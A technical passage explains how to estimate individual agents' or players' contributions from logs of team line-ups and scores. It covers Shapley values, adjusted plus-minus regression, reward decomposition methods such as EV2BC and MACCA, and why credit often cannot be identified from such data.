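An additive model (k = 1) needs data from only one team size because it assumes that an empty team earns nothing. If an empty team may earn an unknown base amount, one size identifies only the differences between agents' contributions. A model with pair terms needs two sizes.

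The range of team sizes also matters. Ten agents have 10 individual terms and 45 pair terms, but they can form only 20 teams of size one or nine, which gives too few scores to estimate 55 unknowns. Recording every team is hard, since a squad of 25 footballers could field about 4.5 million different elevens. Fewer teams can be enough if they are varied enough, but there must be at least as many different teams as terms, which means 325 for a pair model of that squad.

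The three robots in the exchange-value example, which always work in pairs, show the problem with recording teams of only one size. If some set of terms fits their scores, adding 1 to robot 1's own term and subtracting 1 from both of its pair terms gives a different set that fits equally well.

| | Original terms | Changed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Own terms of robots 1, 2 and 3 | 4, 6, 3 | 5, 6, 3 |
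| Pair terms for 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| Scores of the three pairs | 10, 7, 9 | 10, 7, 9 |
| Value of all three together | 13 | 12 |
| Shapley values | 4, 6, 3 | 4, 5.5, 2.5 |

The observed scores stay the same, because every pair that includes robot 1 gains 1 from robot 1's own term and loses 1 from the pair term. But the Shapley value splits each pair term equally between the two robots, so robot 1 gains 1 and loses 1/2 from each of its two pair terms, staying at 4, while robots 2 and 3 each lose 1/2. The log doesn't favor either column, because it has no row with one robot or with three.

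Shifting the terms by 5 instead of 1 even changes the ranking, because robot 2's Shapley value drops to 3.5, below robot 1's. Robot 1 would then earn 9 alone and all three robots would earn only 8 together, which is possible if they get in each other's way.

The same construction works for any single team size m of two or more. Adding m − 1 to one agent's own term and subtracting 1 from each of its pair terms leaves every observed team's total unchanged, because each team that includes the agent contains exactly m − 1 of those pairs. A log with only one team size therefore cannot identify a pair model, however many rows it has.

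The log still supports comparisons between teams of the observed size. Changing robot 1's partner from robot 3 to robot 2 raises the score from 7 to 10, whichever set of terms is true. The exchange values of −0.5, 2.5 and −2 also stay the same, because they use only the scores of pairs. An analyst can use such a log to help decide which robot to swap for which, but not to find out what would happen if the team lost one.

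Yan and colleagues face this problem in their study of basketball, where every starting line-up has five players. They add a penalty like the one in ridge regression to choose one of the many sets of terms that fit. The players' Shapley values depend partly on that choice.

### Anonymous agents

Separating agents' contributions also requires seeing the same agent with different teammates, which is impossible in an anonymous log because agents get new identity numbers in every episode. If one team of two scores 10 and another scores 4, the log contains four agents and two scores, and any split of the 10 within the first team and the 4 within the second fits the data. More episodes would not help, since each adds new agents. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this case degenerate because the agents cannot be separated, so everyone in a group must receive equal credit.

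Their method partly solves this problem, provided the log includes behaviour as well as scores. It describes each agent by what it did, such as how often it took each action in common situations, and groups similar agents together. It then treats each group as a single agent that appears in many episodes. It chooses the grouping in which agents' estimated exchange values vary the most.

In simulations where the true contributions were known, fully anonymous data gave the largest errors, and grouping reduced them considerably. Franzmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to anonymous recordings of people playing Overcooked. In one kitchen layout, imitating the players with high estimated contributions gave an average score of 170.9, compared with 163.3 for imitating the best-scoring teams and 153.3 for imitating everyone. In a second layout, the scores were 114.9, 102.2 and 104.9, in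 the same order. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well the imitation worked, not how accurate the estimates were, because nobody knows those players' true contributions.

Because agents' identities are missing, the method assumes that agents who behave alike contribute alike. Choosing the grouping with the most varied estimates could also favour groupings that fit noise.

A persistent identity number solves the problem only if it refers to the same behaviour throughout. In a replay log, a single estimate for "agent 3" averages over all the policies that agent followed during training. People's behaviour changes too, though usually more slowly. The video game Age of Empires 2 keeps each player's identity across matches, so *What Drives Team Success?* (Elbert, Kosse and colleagues, 2025) could measure players' experience and how often they had played together.

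### Who chose the teams

Estimates from a log with good coverage can still be misleading if whoever formed the teams chose them for reasons related to the result. For example, a manager may put strong agents together or send them to the hardest tasks.

In the earlier example, where the robots act alike 90% of the time, an obvious way to estimate robot 1's contribution is to compare the average reward when it lifts with the average when it waits. The first is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and the second is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The difference is 8.8, but it would be only 4 if the robots acted independently. The extra 4.8 comes from robot 2, which is usually lifting when robot 1 lifts.

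This comparison resembles plus-minus, a sports statistic that measures a team's scoring margin while a player is on the court. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) points out that a player on a dominant team gets a good margin just by playing beside better teammates. A regression that includes both robots corrects for this and gives robot 1 an effect of 4, but the regression has to include every team member. Some basketball ratings leave out players with few minutes while keeping the periods in which they played. According to *Dummy RAPM* (2026), the model may then attribute the missing players' contributions to the teammates who tend to play with them.

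Task difficulty is harder to correct for, because the log may not record it. Suppose a crew always includes either robot A, which adds 6 to any crew's reward, or robot B, which adds 4. The rest of the crew earns 10 on an easy shift and 2 on a hard one. The manager knows that A is better and gives it hard shifts 80% of the time, while B gets easy shifts 80% of the time.

| | Hard shift | Easy shift | Average, as the manager assigns them | Average, if assigned by coin flip |
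|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew with A | 8 | 16 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Crew with B | 6 | 14 | 12.4 | 10 |

The better robot appears to be worse by 2.8. If the log records which shifts were hard, the analyst can compare A and B within each kind of shift and find the true difference of 2. Without that information, adding rows makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their basketball data, since a coach may rest a star player against a weak opponent to avoid injury. The risk also arises in logs of trained agents if the agents acted on something the log leaves out, such as a camera image showing which crates were light.

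Assigning agents to teams and tasks at random removes this bias, because an agent's ability is then unrelated to who its teammates are or how difficult its task is. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) did this with people. They first tested each person alone on three kinds of problem, then randomly assigned people to groups of three, with one member from each third of the ability range. Most people worked in four different groups over two visits. The final sample had 255 people and 343 groups.

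Weidmann and Deming predicted each group's performance from its members' individual scores and measured how far the actual result was above or below the prediction. A person's "team player" index is the average of that gap over the groups they joined. They stress that a single random assignment is not enough, because one good result could be due to any of the group's three members or to how they happened to work together. People have to join new groups before it is possible to see whether good results follow a particular person.

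People differed in how much they affected their group's performance. The standard deviation of a person's total effect was 0.244 standard deviations of group performance, or 0.129 after accounting for individual skill at the same tasks. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 0.129 about 3% of the time. The individual estimates were noisy even with four groups per person, so the experiment gives better evidence that team players exist than of who they are. On a new code-breaking task, groups with a higher average index did somewhat better, but with only 85 groups the result could easily have been chance.

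An analyst with a fixed log cannot reassign team members but can look for randomness already in the log. Elbert and colleagues use the matchmaking system of Age of Empires 2, which forms temporary teams automatically. The teams are only partly random, because the system matches players by rating and lets friends join as a group. Training logs can be a better source of randomness. Many learning algorithms make each agent sometimes take a random action to explore, independently of its teammates, and those actions amount to a small randomised experiment.

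### Credit from randomly sampled teams

*Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) assumes that the coalitions in the log are independent draws from some fixed distribution and that future coalitions will come from the same one. The aim is to learn a model that is very likely to be right about most coalitions from that distribution.

This is feasible for games in which a coalition's value is a sum of terms for pairs of agents. For some other games, no fast algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. One example is a game in which each agent controls one link in a network and the value is the amount that can flow through the network.

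Balcan and colleagues also prove that for any game, a moderate number of samples is enough to find payments that are probably stable, meaning that a newly drawn coalition is unlikely to be able to earn more than its members receive. Finding these payments doesn't require an accurate model of the game, but their stability is a weak guarantee for measuring contribution. If the log contains only pairs, the guarantee covers only pairs. If the robots always act alike, paying them 9 and 1 is as stable as 5 and 5, because neither ever appears alone.

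Whether a sample of teams and their values is enough to estimate the Shapley value depends on how the teams were sampled and on what the analyst can assume about their values. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017) study this problem in *Statistical Cost Sharing*. They write about dividing costs, such as a phone's battery use among its apps, but the mathematics is the same for rewards.

| Assumption about values | How the log samples teams | How close an estimate can get |
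|---|---|---|
| None, apart from bounded values | A size at random, then a random team of that size | As close as desired |
| Additive | Each agent present independently | As close as desired |
| Diminishing returns, with curvature κ | Each agent present by coin flip | Within a factor of √(1 − κ), the best possible |
| Diminishing returns, with curvature κ | Each agent present independently, with other probabilities | Within a factor of 1 − κ |
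| Coverage functions | Each agent present by coin flip | No fixed factor |

"Diminishing returns" means that an agent never makes a team worse and never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one inside it. The curvature κ limits the decline, so an agent adds at least 1 − κ times as much to the full team as it would achieve alone. If κ is 0.75, the factor under coin flips is √0.25 = 0.5, so the estimate may be anywhere from half to twice the true value. These guarantees don't cover the two crate-moving robots, because each contributes more with the other than alone.

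The error remains even with a very large sample, because coin flips rarely produce small or large teams. With 100 agents, about 96% of teams have between 40 and 60 members. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of team an agent could join, so about four-fifths of its weight is on sizes outside that range. Sampling a size first, as in the table's first row, fixes this by making every size equally common.

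A log of many teams may not reveal each agent's contribution when a team's value is a coverage function, which counts how many different things the team covers, such as the rooms its cameras can see. Suppose 20 of 40 agents can each see the same single room, and the other 20 can each see the same 100 other rooms. One agent from each half is enough to see all 101. If teams are formed by coin flips, a team has no agents from a given half only about once in a million times, so practically every row of the log has the value 101. The Shapley value is 0.05 for each agent in the first half and 5 for each in the second, but we cannot tell from the log which half is which.

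A model that always predicts 101 would be almost perfectly accurate on new teams drawn in the same way. Balkanski and colleagues note that coverage functions are learnable in this sense, even though their Shapley values cannot be estimated from such samples. Accurate predictions on held-out rows of the log therefore don't prove that the credit assigned to each agent is accurate.

Balkanski and colleagues also propose the data-dependent Shapley value, a different measure that can be estimated from any log of this kind. It divides each observed team's value equally among its members, then averages over the log. The estimate approaches its target as the log grows, for any bounded game and any way of sampling teams. But the measure doesn't isolate what each agent contributes, because an agent that adds nothing and always works with one productive partner receives half of the value they produce.

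## Estimating contributions from team line-ups and scores

The simplest logs record who took part and how the team scored, but not what anyone did. Match records in sport and lists of co-authored papers often look like this. Estimating each member's contribution from such logs requires comparing the scores of teams with different members.

### Regressing scores on membership

*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* gives an example in which a squad of five players, A to E, plays a ten-minute game with three on court at a time. A line-up's margin is the number of points by which it outscored its opponents.

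| Line-up | Minutes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, D | 3 | 2 |
| C, D, E | 2 | −1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | −2 |
| A, B, E | 1 | 0 |

B's plus-minus, the total margin while B was on court, is 3 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 3. Only A's is higher, at 5. Regression instead looks for one rating βᵢ per player, such that the ratings in each line-up add up to its margin as closely as possible:

margin of team C = Σ βᵢ (over the members i of C) + noise

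With five ratings and five margins, we can find an exact fit by hand. Replacing C with D beside A and B lowers the margin from 3 to 2, so C is worth 1 more than D. Replacing D with E lowers it from 2 to 0, so D is worth 2 more than E. C, D and E together had a margin of −1, so their ratings are 1, 0 and −2. The fourth line-up then gives B a rating of 0, and the first gives A a rating of 2, so B's good plus-minus came from playing beside A.

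However, only the fourth line-up separates A from B, and it played for one minute. If it had lost that minute by 1 point instead of 2, A and B would both have a rating of 1. Ridge regression, with line-ups weighted by playing time, gives less extreme ratings of 1.64 for A and 0.35 for B.

Sports analysts call this approach adjusted plus-minus. Hvattum (2019) traces plus-minus ratings back to at least the 1950s, while *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* dates the regression version in basketball to 2004 and the ridge version to 2010. Each row of the basketball data covers a stretch of play without substitutions. A player counts as 1 on the home side, −1 on the away side and 0 on the bench, and the outcome is the home side's margin per 100 possessions. The ratings therefore adjust for opponents as well as teammates.

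The ridge penalty pulls every rating towards zero, the league average. Some versions instead pull each rating towards a prediction from the player's individual statistics. This helps with players who have few minutes, but it also brings in any errors in those statistics. In the 1980s, employees of the home team kept the NBA's statistics, and in some official records the home side has more steals than there were turnovers that could have been steals.

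In ice hockey, goals are so rare that ratings based on them are very noisy. Macdonald therefore also fitted models to shots, which are much more common. The resulting ratings measure a player's contribution to shots, which may differ from their contribution to goals.

These models leave most of the variation in results unexplained. For each of 16 NBA seasons, *Dummy RAPM* fitted ratings to games up to February and used them to predict the margins of March and April games. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation, even though the model was given the line-ups that had played. Accounting for the number of little-used players on each side reduced the typical error only slightly, from 12.897 to 12.856 points, but it helped in 13 of the 16 seasons. Some of the unexplained variation is luck, so it doesn't show that the ratings are wrong, but it does mean that a reliable rating needs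 many games.

### What the regression assumes

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, applies the same kind of regression to economists' research output and inventors' patents, and sets out what it assumes:

- Each person contributes the same amount to every team. Bonhomme uses at most five consecutive years of data because this is hard to believe over longer periods.
- Who joins a team is unrelated to the luck that team will have. Good workers may seek each other out, but nobody may join a project because they already know it will go well.
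- Luck is independent from one team to the next, so a group that keeps working together gains no lasting advantage from doing so.
- Positions within the team don't matter, only who its members are.

A log of trained agents can easily violate these assumptions. For example, agents that trained together may work better with each other than with other agents.

Ratings are also noisy for people who appear in few teams, so the spread of the ratings exaggerates the real differences between people. Bonhomme found it important to correct for this. Both datasets showed that strong contributors raise each other's output, which a sum of individual ratings cannot represent.

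When contributions don't simply add up, an agent's rating depends on how often its teammates take part. In the crate-moving example, robot 1 adds 2 if robot 2 is waiting and 6 if robot 2 is lifting. If the robots act independently and robot 2 lifts a share p of the time, the regression (with a base amount) gives robot 1 a rating of 2 + 4p, which is 4 if robot 2 lifts half the time and 5.2 if it lifts 80% of the time. Both ratings are correct averages for their own logs, so two analysts with different logs could correctly rate the same robot differently. When every agent is independently present half the time, the ratings equal the Banzhaf values.

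### Adding terms for pairs and larger groups

Yan and colleagues extend the regression with a model they call a cooperative game abstraction. It has four steps.

The first is to split the value of a team into one weight for every group of agents inside it, as described earlier:

v(C) = Σ ω_S (over all non-empty groups S within C)

For the robots, the weights are ω₁ = 2, ω₂ = 4 and ω₁₂ = 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. Ten agents would need 1,023 weights.

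The second step is to drop the weights for all groups larger than some size k, called the order of the model. A first-order model keeps only individual weights and is the same as the membership regression. A second-order model adds one weight per pair.

The third is to choose the remaining weights by least squares, minimising the sum of (v̂(C) − v(C))² over the teams in the log, where v̂ is the model's prediction. This is the membership regression with an extra column for each pair of agents, equal to 1 when both are in the team.

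The last step is to calculate the Shapley values by dividing each group's weight equally among its members:

φᵢ = Σ ω_S / |S| (over all groups S that include i)

In a second-order model, this is an agent's own weight plus half of each of its pair weights, which gives the robots 4 and 6, as before. This takes one weighted sum, whereas a model without this structure would first have to predict the value of many coalitions.

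Leaving out a weight that matters distorts the others. A first-order model fitted to the robots' three team values gives them weights of 3.33 and 5.33. It overestimates what each robot earns alone by 1.33 and underestimates what they earn together by the same amount. The weights are also the model's Shapley values, and they add up to 8.67 instead of 10. (A base amount would bring them to 4 and 6 if the log included every joint action equally often, but the model would then predict −1 when both robots wait.)

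### From errors in team values to errors in credit

Any fitted model gets some team values wrong. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can affect the Shapley values of n agents:

Σ (error in φᵢ)² ≤ (2/n) × Σ (error in v(C))²

The left side sums over agents, and the right side sums over all coalitions. The worst case occurs when the errors are in the values of the full team and the empty team. For example, if the model overestimates what the two robots earn together by 2, each robot's Shapley value is too high by 1.

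Errors spread evenly over the coalitions affect the Shapley values much less, because each Shapley value averages many marginal contributions and the errors partly cancel. The expected sum of squared errors in the Shapley values is then at most 6/n times the average squared error per coalition. With ten agents and an average squared error of 1, the expected sum is at most 0.6, so the typical error per agent is at most about 0.25.

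These limits are less reassuring for someone working from a log, because they include the errors for coalitions that the log doesn't contain. A missing weight also pushes the predictions for particular teams in a consistent direction. Simulations by Yan and colleagues suggest that this error can grow without limit as the number of agents and the size of the omitted groups increase.

### Two tests of the model

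Yan and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents, where they could run any team. In the task, three agents have limited time to reach three landmarks, and the team loses points for collisions, so it does best when each agent heads for a different landmark. They trained 12 teams of three, then scored all 7,140 teams of three that could be formed from the 36 agents. They used 50% of the teams to fit the models, 10% to choose settings and 40% to test the predictions.

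The first-order model had a mean squared error of 0.79 on the test teams, and adding pair weights cut it to 0.07. DeepSet, a neural network that predicts a score from a set of members, had a lower error of 0.042. The pair weights showed that agents that had trained together worked much better with each other than with agents from other teams.

In a second test, the researchers used each model to pick two teammates for each of the 36 agents, from those that the agent had not trained with. They then compared the resulting team's score with that of the best available team. Teams picked with the second-order model and with DeepSet both reached more than about 95% of the best possible score, while teams picked with the first-order model scored poorly. The second-order model did better than DeepSet despite its larger prediction error.

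These results are good evidence that pair weights help to predict how teams of three will score and to choose between those teams, but not that the Shapley values are right. All the teams were the same size, so their scores cannot identify the Shapley values of a second-order model. The researchers also didn't run smaller teams, which would have let them check the values directly.

The second study used 7,380 NBA games from six seasons. The data recorded which side won, so the model gave each starting line-up a strength v̂ and set the probability that line-up A beats line-up B to

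exp(v̂(A)) / [exp(v̂(A)) + exp(v̂(B))]

Adding pair weights barely reduced prediction error this time. The error was 0.631 for the first-order model, 0.627 for the second-order model and 0.630 for DeepSet, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. Third-order terms gave no further improvement. The models predicted the winner correctly about 65% of the time.

Nobody knows the true contributions of NBA players, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. The second-order model rated All-Star teams, whose games were not in the data, far above 99% of randomly formed teams. When they replaced each All-Star with a random teammate from his usual club, the predicted strength fell sharply. This suggests the model had learned something about individual players, not just which clubs usually win.

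The players' Shapley values also rose with their salaries and with two standard measures of player value. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* evaluates its ratings by how well they agree with established ones, because there is no ground truth. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several measures can share the same error. A player on a successful team may get good ratings and a high salary partly because of his teammates.

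### When extra terms help

Extra terms help most when agents affect each other's performance and the log has enough varied teams to measure those effects. The simulated agents met both conditions. A second-order model of 36 agents has 666 weights, and the researchers fitted it to 3,570 different teams. In basketball, most line-ups play together only briefly, and the sum of the players' ratings already captures most of what can be predicted.

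Without enough teams, the extra terms can change the ratings even when there is no new evidence. Adding every pair to the five-player example gives 15 unknowns but still only five margins. Ridge regression now rates B above C, reversing their earlier order, although the margins are the same. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* concludes that results for groups of more than two players are untenable with this approach.

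It is sensible to start with the additive model and add pair terms only if they are identifiable from the log and clearly improve predictions for teams left out of the fitting.

Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, offer a compromise for line-ups with little data. Their model gives each line-up its own rating but penalises it for moving away from the sum of its players' ratings. If we ignore opponents, a line-up with n observations gets the rating

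(n × its average score + λ × the sum of its players' ratings) / (n + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For example, the two robots earn 2 and 4 alone, which add up to 6, but average 10 together. With λ = 20, the estimate for the pair is 6.8 after 5 joint observations and 9.6 after 180. The joint effect counts for little until there is enough evidence for it.

An NBA team uses more than 600 line-ups in a season, and the average line-up plays only 25 to 30 possessions. The method improved predictions most for line-ups with so few possessions. For line-ups that had never played, its error was about 5% lower than the error from predicting the league average. For line-ups with several hundred possessions, using their past scores alone worked almost as well.

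Much of the newest work on Shapley values deals with a different problem, in which the analyst can evaluate any coalition but wants to evaluate as few as possible. *ShapleyOG* (2026) and *ShaplEIG* (2026) both present methods that choose coalitions based on the values already obtained. *ShaplEIG* gives the example of three players, two of whom matter and interact while the third adds almost nothing. Its method evaluates the two important players together, whereas picking a pair at random would miss that combination two times out of three.

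An analyst with a fixed log can't request the missing pair. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) is closer to what is possible with a log, because it begins by fitting a regression to a sample of coalitions and their values. The analyst could fit the same regression to logged teams, but couldn't choose which teams were in the sample.

### Estimating exchange values from few teams

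Exchange values suit squads whose members never all play at once. A football club, for example, may use 20 or more players in a season but can't field more than 11 together. *A model-based restricted shapley value to measure the players' contribution* (2026) instead proposes a restricted Shapley value for such squads.

If the log contains every team of a given size, an agent's exchange value is the average score of the teams with it minus the average score of the teams without it. There is a close link to the regression. When every such team appears equally often, the regression ratings β satisfy

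EVᵢ = n/(n − 1) × (βᵢ − average β)

whether or not contributions really add up. The three robots that always work in pairs have ratings of 4, 6 and 3, with an average of 4.33. The formula gives −0.5, 2.5 and −2, the same exchange values as before.

The regression and the simple difference of averages give different answers when some teams are missing, because only the regression adjusts for who an agent's teammates were. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate exchange values by sampling teams, which gives the right answer on average if the sample is random. But the estimate for an agent that appears in only a few teams can be far off.

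EV-Clustering, described earlier, addresses this problem by estimating one exchange value per group of agents and choosing the grouping in which these estimates vary most. If a group contains ten agents with three games each, its estimate averages over thirty games instead of three.

Suppose four agents contribute 1, 1, 5 and 5 to any team. Grouping agents with equal contributions gives two groups with average contributions of 1 and 5, so their exchange values are far apart. If each group instead has one agent who contributes 1 and one who contributes 5, both averages are 3 and every exchange value is zero. The correct grouping is the one with the most varied estimates.

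This reasoning depends on agents' contributions adding up, and Franzmeyer and colleagues prove the result only for that case. An agent that is excellent with one partner and useless with others has no single contribution to group it by. In simulated games of Overcooked, where each agent had a fixed skill level, the method reduced the variation in skill within groups by about 89% when half the possible teams were observed. The groups were less accurate when fewer teams were observed.

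For anonymous logs, the researchers also grouped agents by behaviour. In Overcooked, they recorded how often each agent took each action in the 200 most common situations, then compressed these frequencies into three numbers per agent. In StarCraft, they treated each agent's actions as words in a document and looked for short sequences that distinguished that agent from the others.

### Imitating only the agents with high estimates

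To imitate only the better agents, Franzmeyer and colleagues adapt behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to give high probability to the actions in the log. Their version, EV2BC, uses only the actions of agents whose exchange value is above a threshold c, by minimising

L = −Σ log π(a | s) (over the logged actions a, in states s, of agents with EV > c)

The Overcooked experiments used 100 simulated cooks with skill settings from −1 (actively obstructing the other cook) to 1 (playing almost perfectly). In one dataset, the settings were spread evenly. In the other, three-quarters of the cooks played almost perfectly and a quarter were saboteurs. With data from every possible pair of cooks, the exchange values closely followed the skill settings. This result supports the estimates more directly than the success of the imitation does, because it compares them with a known cause of good and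 bad results.

The StarCraft data were much sparser. The researchers built a pool of 200 agents by saving policies at the start, middle and end of training. They recorded 100 teams chosen at random from about a billion possible ones, and gave every agent a new identity in each game.

The table shows a new team's average score over five runs when it copied everyone in the log, only the high-scoring teams, or only the agents with high exchange values. A single trained policy controlled every member of the new team.

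| Task | Everyone | High-scoring teams | High-value agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, cramped kitchen, mixed skills | 10.8 | 54.2 | 91.6 |
| Overcooked, cramped kitchen, a quarter saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Overcooked, ring-shaped kitchen, mixed skills | 15.4 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Overcooked, ring-shaped kitchen, a quarter saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| StarCraft, three agents | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
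| StarCraft, five agents | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, six agents | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Copying high-value agents did best in six of the seven tasks. In Overcooked, an offline reinforcement learning method that received the team's score as a reward at the end of each game did worse than copying everyone on all four simulated datasets.

The exception was the ring-shaped kitchen with saboteurs, where copying high-scoring teams did slightly better. Games in that dataset averaged a score of only 3, so the scores may have contained too little information to tell the cooks apart.

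The StarCraft results are less clear-cut than the gains in the cramped kitchen. With five or six agents, the advantage over copying high-scoring teams was about as large as the variation between runs. EV2BC also worked much better in StarCraft when the researchers first discarded games with low team scores, perhaps because some agents in those games blocked any progress. The last column for StarCraft therefore reflects selection by both team score and exchange value, and doesn't show how well exchange values would have worked alone.

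## Training a model to split the team reward among agents

With full trajectories, an analyst can estimate each agent's share of the reward at each step, not just one rating per agent. The usual method is to train a neural network that predicts an individual reward r̂ᵢ for every agent. The log has no true values for these rewards, so training can only compare their sum with the team reward R, by minimising the average of

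(R − Σ r̂ᵢ)²

over the log. (VDN and QMIX, which a later section covers, split long-run value instead of reward.)

### What a perfect fit leaves open

Even if the predicted rewards always add up to the team reward, the individual rewards can be wrong. Each of these three splits fits the two robots' rewards exactly:

| | Team reward | Equal split | All to robot 1 | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
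| Both lift | 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 | 4 and 6 |
| Only robot 1 lifts | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only robot 2 lifts | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Infinitely many other splits give the same team reward, because adding any function of the state and joint action to one robot's reward and subtracting it from the other's leaves the sum unchanged. More data doesn't help choose among them, since they all have a training error of zero.

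The simplest assumption that narrows the choice of split is that each agent's reward depends only on its own observation and action. Suppose f₁ + f₂ and g₁ + g₂ both fit the team reward, where f₁ and g₁ depend only on what robot 1 saw and did, and f₂ and g₂ only on what robot 2 saw and did. Then f₁ − g₁ = g₂ − f₂. The left side depends only on robot 1's data and the right side only on robot 2's, so if the log contains every combination of the two, both sides must be constant. The two splits can then differ only by a fixed amount moved from one robot to the other, so both give the same difference in a robot's reward between lifting and waiting.

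If both robots observe the same thing, such as the time of day, the amount moved can depend on it. Using the same network for both robots removes the remaining freedom, because adding a constant to that network's output would change the sum.

But this assumption rules out the robots' joint bonus of 4, which depends on both actions. If the log contains all four joint actions equally often, the best model of this kind is the additive one from earlier, which is off by 1 on every team reward. Because the robots' rewards have no noise, this error shows that the assumption is wrong, but in a noisy log it could easily be mistaken for random variation.

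### Logs that mix skilled and unskilled agents

*Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a network that takes only one agent's observation and action as input. Its method, called shared individual trajectories, is for logs in which some agents perform much better than others. In the paper's example, two workers each control a robotic arm to lift a large object together, and one worker is more proficient. An offline learner that treats all the team's data as equally good may train one arm to copy the less proficient worker.

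The method has three stages:

1. Several copies of the reward network learn to predict the team reward as Σ λᵢfᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ). The weights λᵢ come from attention, a technique that compares each agent's data with the global state and produces positive weights that add up to 1. An agent's estimated reward is λᵢfᵢ, averaged over the copies.
2. The method separates each team trajectory into individual ones and ranks them by estimated reward. Agents of the same type then share a pool of these trajectories, and training draws more often on the better ones.
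3. An offline learner trains on the pool, giving less weight to rewards on which the copies disagree.

Tian and colleagues built logs by combining random, medium and expert policies in the same team. They used 22 datasets from StarCraft, simple particle simulations and simulated robots, each with 10,000 trajectories. Their method had the best average return on all 22. In a low-quality log of a StarCraft battle with three agents, the recorded teams had an average return of 2.9. Their method reached 11.1, compared with 5.2 for ICQ, a leading offline learner that relies only on actions found in the log. When all agents in a log were equally skilled, their method did about as well as ICQ.

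Because the researchers knew which policy controlled each agent in these logs, they could also check the estimated credit directly. In one StarCraft log, a random policy controlled one agent of each of two types, and expert policies controlled the other three agents. The method estimated lower rewards for the random agents than for the experts of the same type. This is good evidence that it can distinguish very good agents from very bad ones, which is enough for choosing which agents to imitate.

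It is weaker evidence about the size of each contribution. Because the weights λᵢ depend on every agent's data, the model can represent joint effects, but the ambiguity returns. For the two robots, suppose each action has the relative weight below, and λᵢ is the weight of robot i's chosen action divided by the sum of both chosen actions' weights.

| | Robot 1 lifts | Robot 1 waits | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
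|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One set of rewards f | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Another set of rewards f | 14 | 3 | 6 | −2 |

Both sets reproduce all four team rewards exactly. When both robots lift, each has a weight of one half, so their credits are 4 and 6 under the first set and 7 and 3 under the second. Training several copies of the network can reveal this kind of ambiguity if the copies disagree, but they may still agree when the split is ambiguous because they share the same design and training data.

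### MACCA and its learned masks

MACCA, short for Multi-Agent Causal Credit Assignment, tries to learn which variables affect each agent's reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *MACCA*, describe the task as a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences over time. Arrows run from states and actions to individual rewards, which nobody observes, and from those to the team reward:

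rᵢ = f(cᵢˢ ⊙ s, cᵢᵃ ⊙ a, i) + noise

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here s and a contain the state and action variables of all the agents. The masks cᵢˢ and cᵢᵃ are lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them by the variables entry by entry, so a zero removes a variable. If robot 1's action mask is (1, 0), its reward depends on its own action but not on robot 2's.

One network predicts the masks at every step and a second predicts the individual rewards. They train together on the loss

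(R − Σ r̂ᵢ)² + λ₁ Σ ‖ĉᵢˢ‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖ĉᵢᵃ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the entries of a mask. The last two terms penalise masks that keep many variables. In practice few predicted entries reach exactly zero, so MACCA also sets small ones to zero.

The individual rewards r̂ᵢ then replace the team reward in an existing offline learner. Such learners usually train an agent's value estimate Qᵢ towards a target, which is the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With MACCA, agent i's target becomes r̂ᵢ + γQᵢ(oᵢ′, aᵢ′), where oᵢ′ is its next observation and aᵢ′ is the action its policy would take there. Wang and colleagues combined MACCA with ICQ, CQL and OMAR. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, and OMAR adds a search for better actions to CQL.

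### Testing the identifiability claim

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that both the masks and the reward function f can be identified from the log. The 2025 journal version makes the same claim. The theorem assumes that the log includes the full state, the joint action and the team reward, that individual rewards add up to the team reward, and that the noise is independent and additive. It also assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, which together mean that variables are statistically independent exactly when the diagram implies it.

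The robots' bonus of 4 provides a counterexample. All of these descriptions have the form that MACCA assumes and produce the same log:

| | Actions that affect robot 1's reward | Actions that affect robot 2's reward | Credit when both lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 gets the bonus | Both | Its own | 6 and 4 |
| Robot 2 gets the bonus | Its own | Both | 2 and 8 |
| Robot 1 gets everything | Both | None | 10 and 0 |

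Independence tests cannot tell the three descriptions apart, because the tests can use only observed variables and the team reward depends on both actions in all three. The penalty on the masks makes the problem worse. The first two descriptions keep three action variables in total and the third keeps only two, so the penalty favours giving one robot all the credit. Giving all the credit to robot 2 would incur the same penalty.

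Removing the bonus doesn't fully solve the problem. The team reward would then be 2 if robot 1 lifts plus 4 if robot 2 lifts, but MACCA could credit each robot with the other's lift without increasing its training loss, because nothing in the model ties an agent's reward to its own action.

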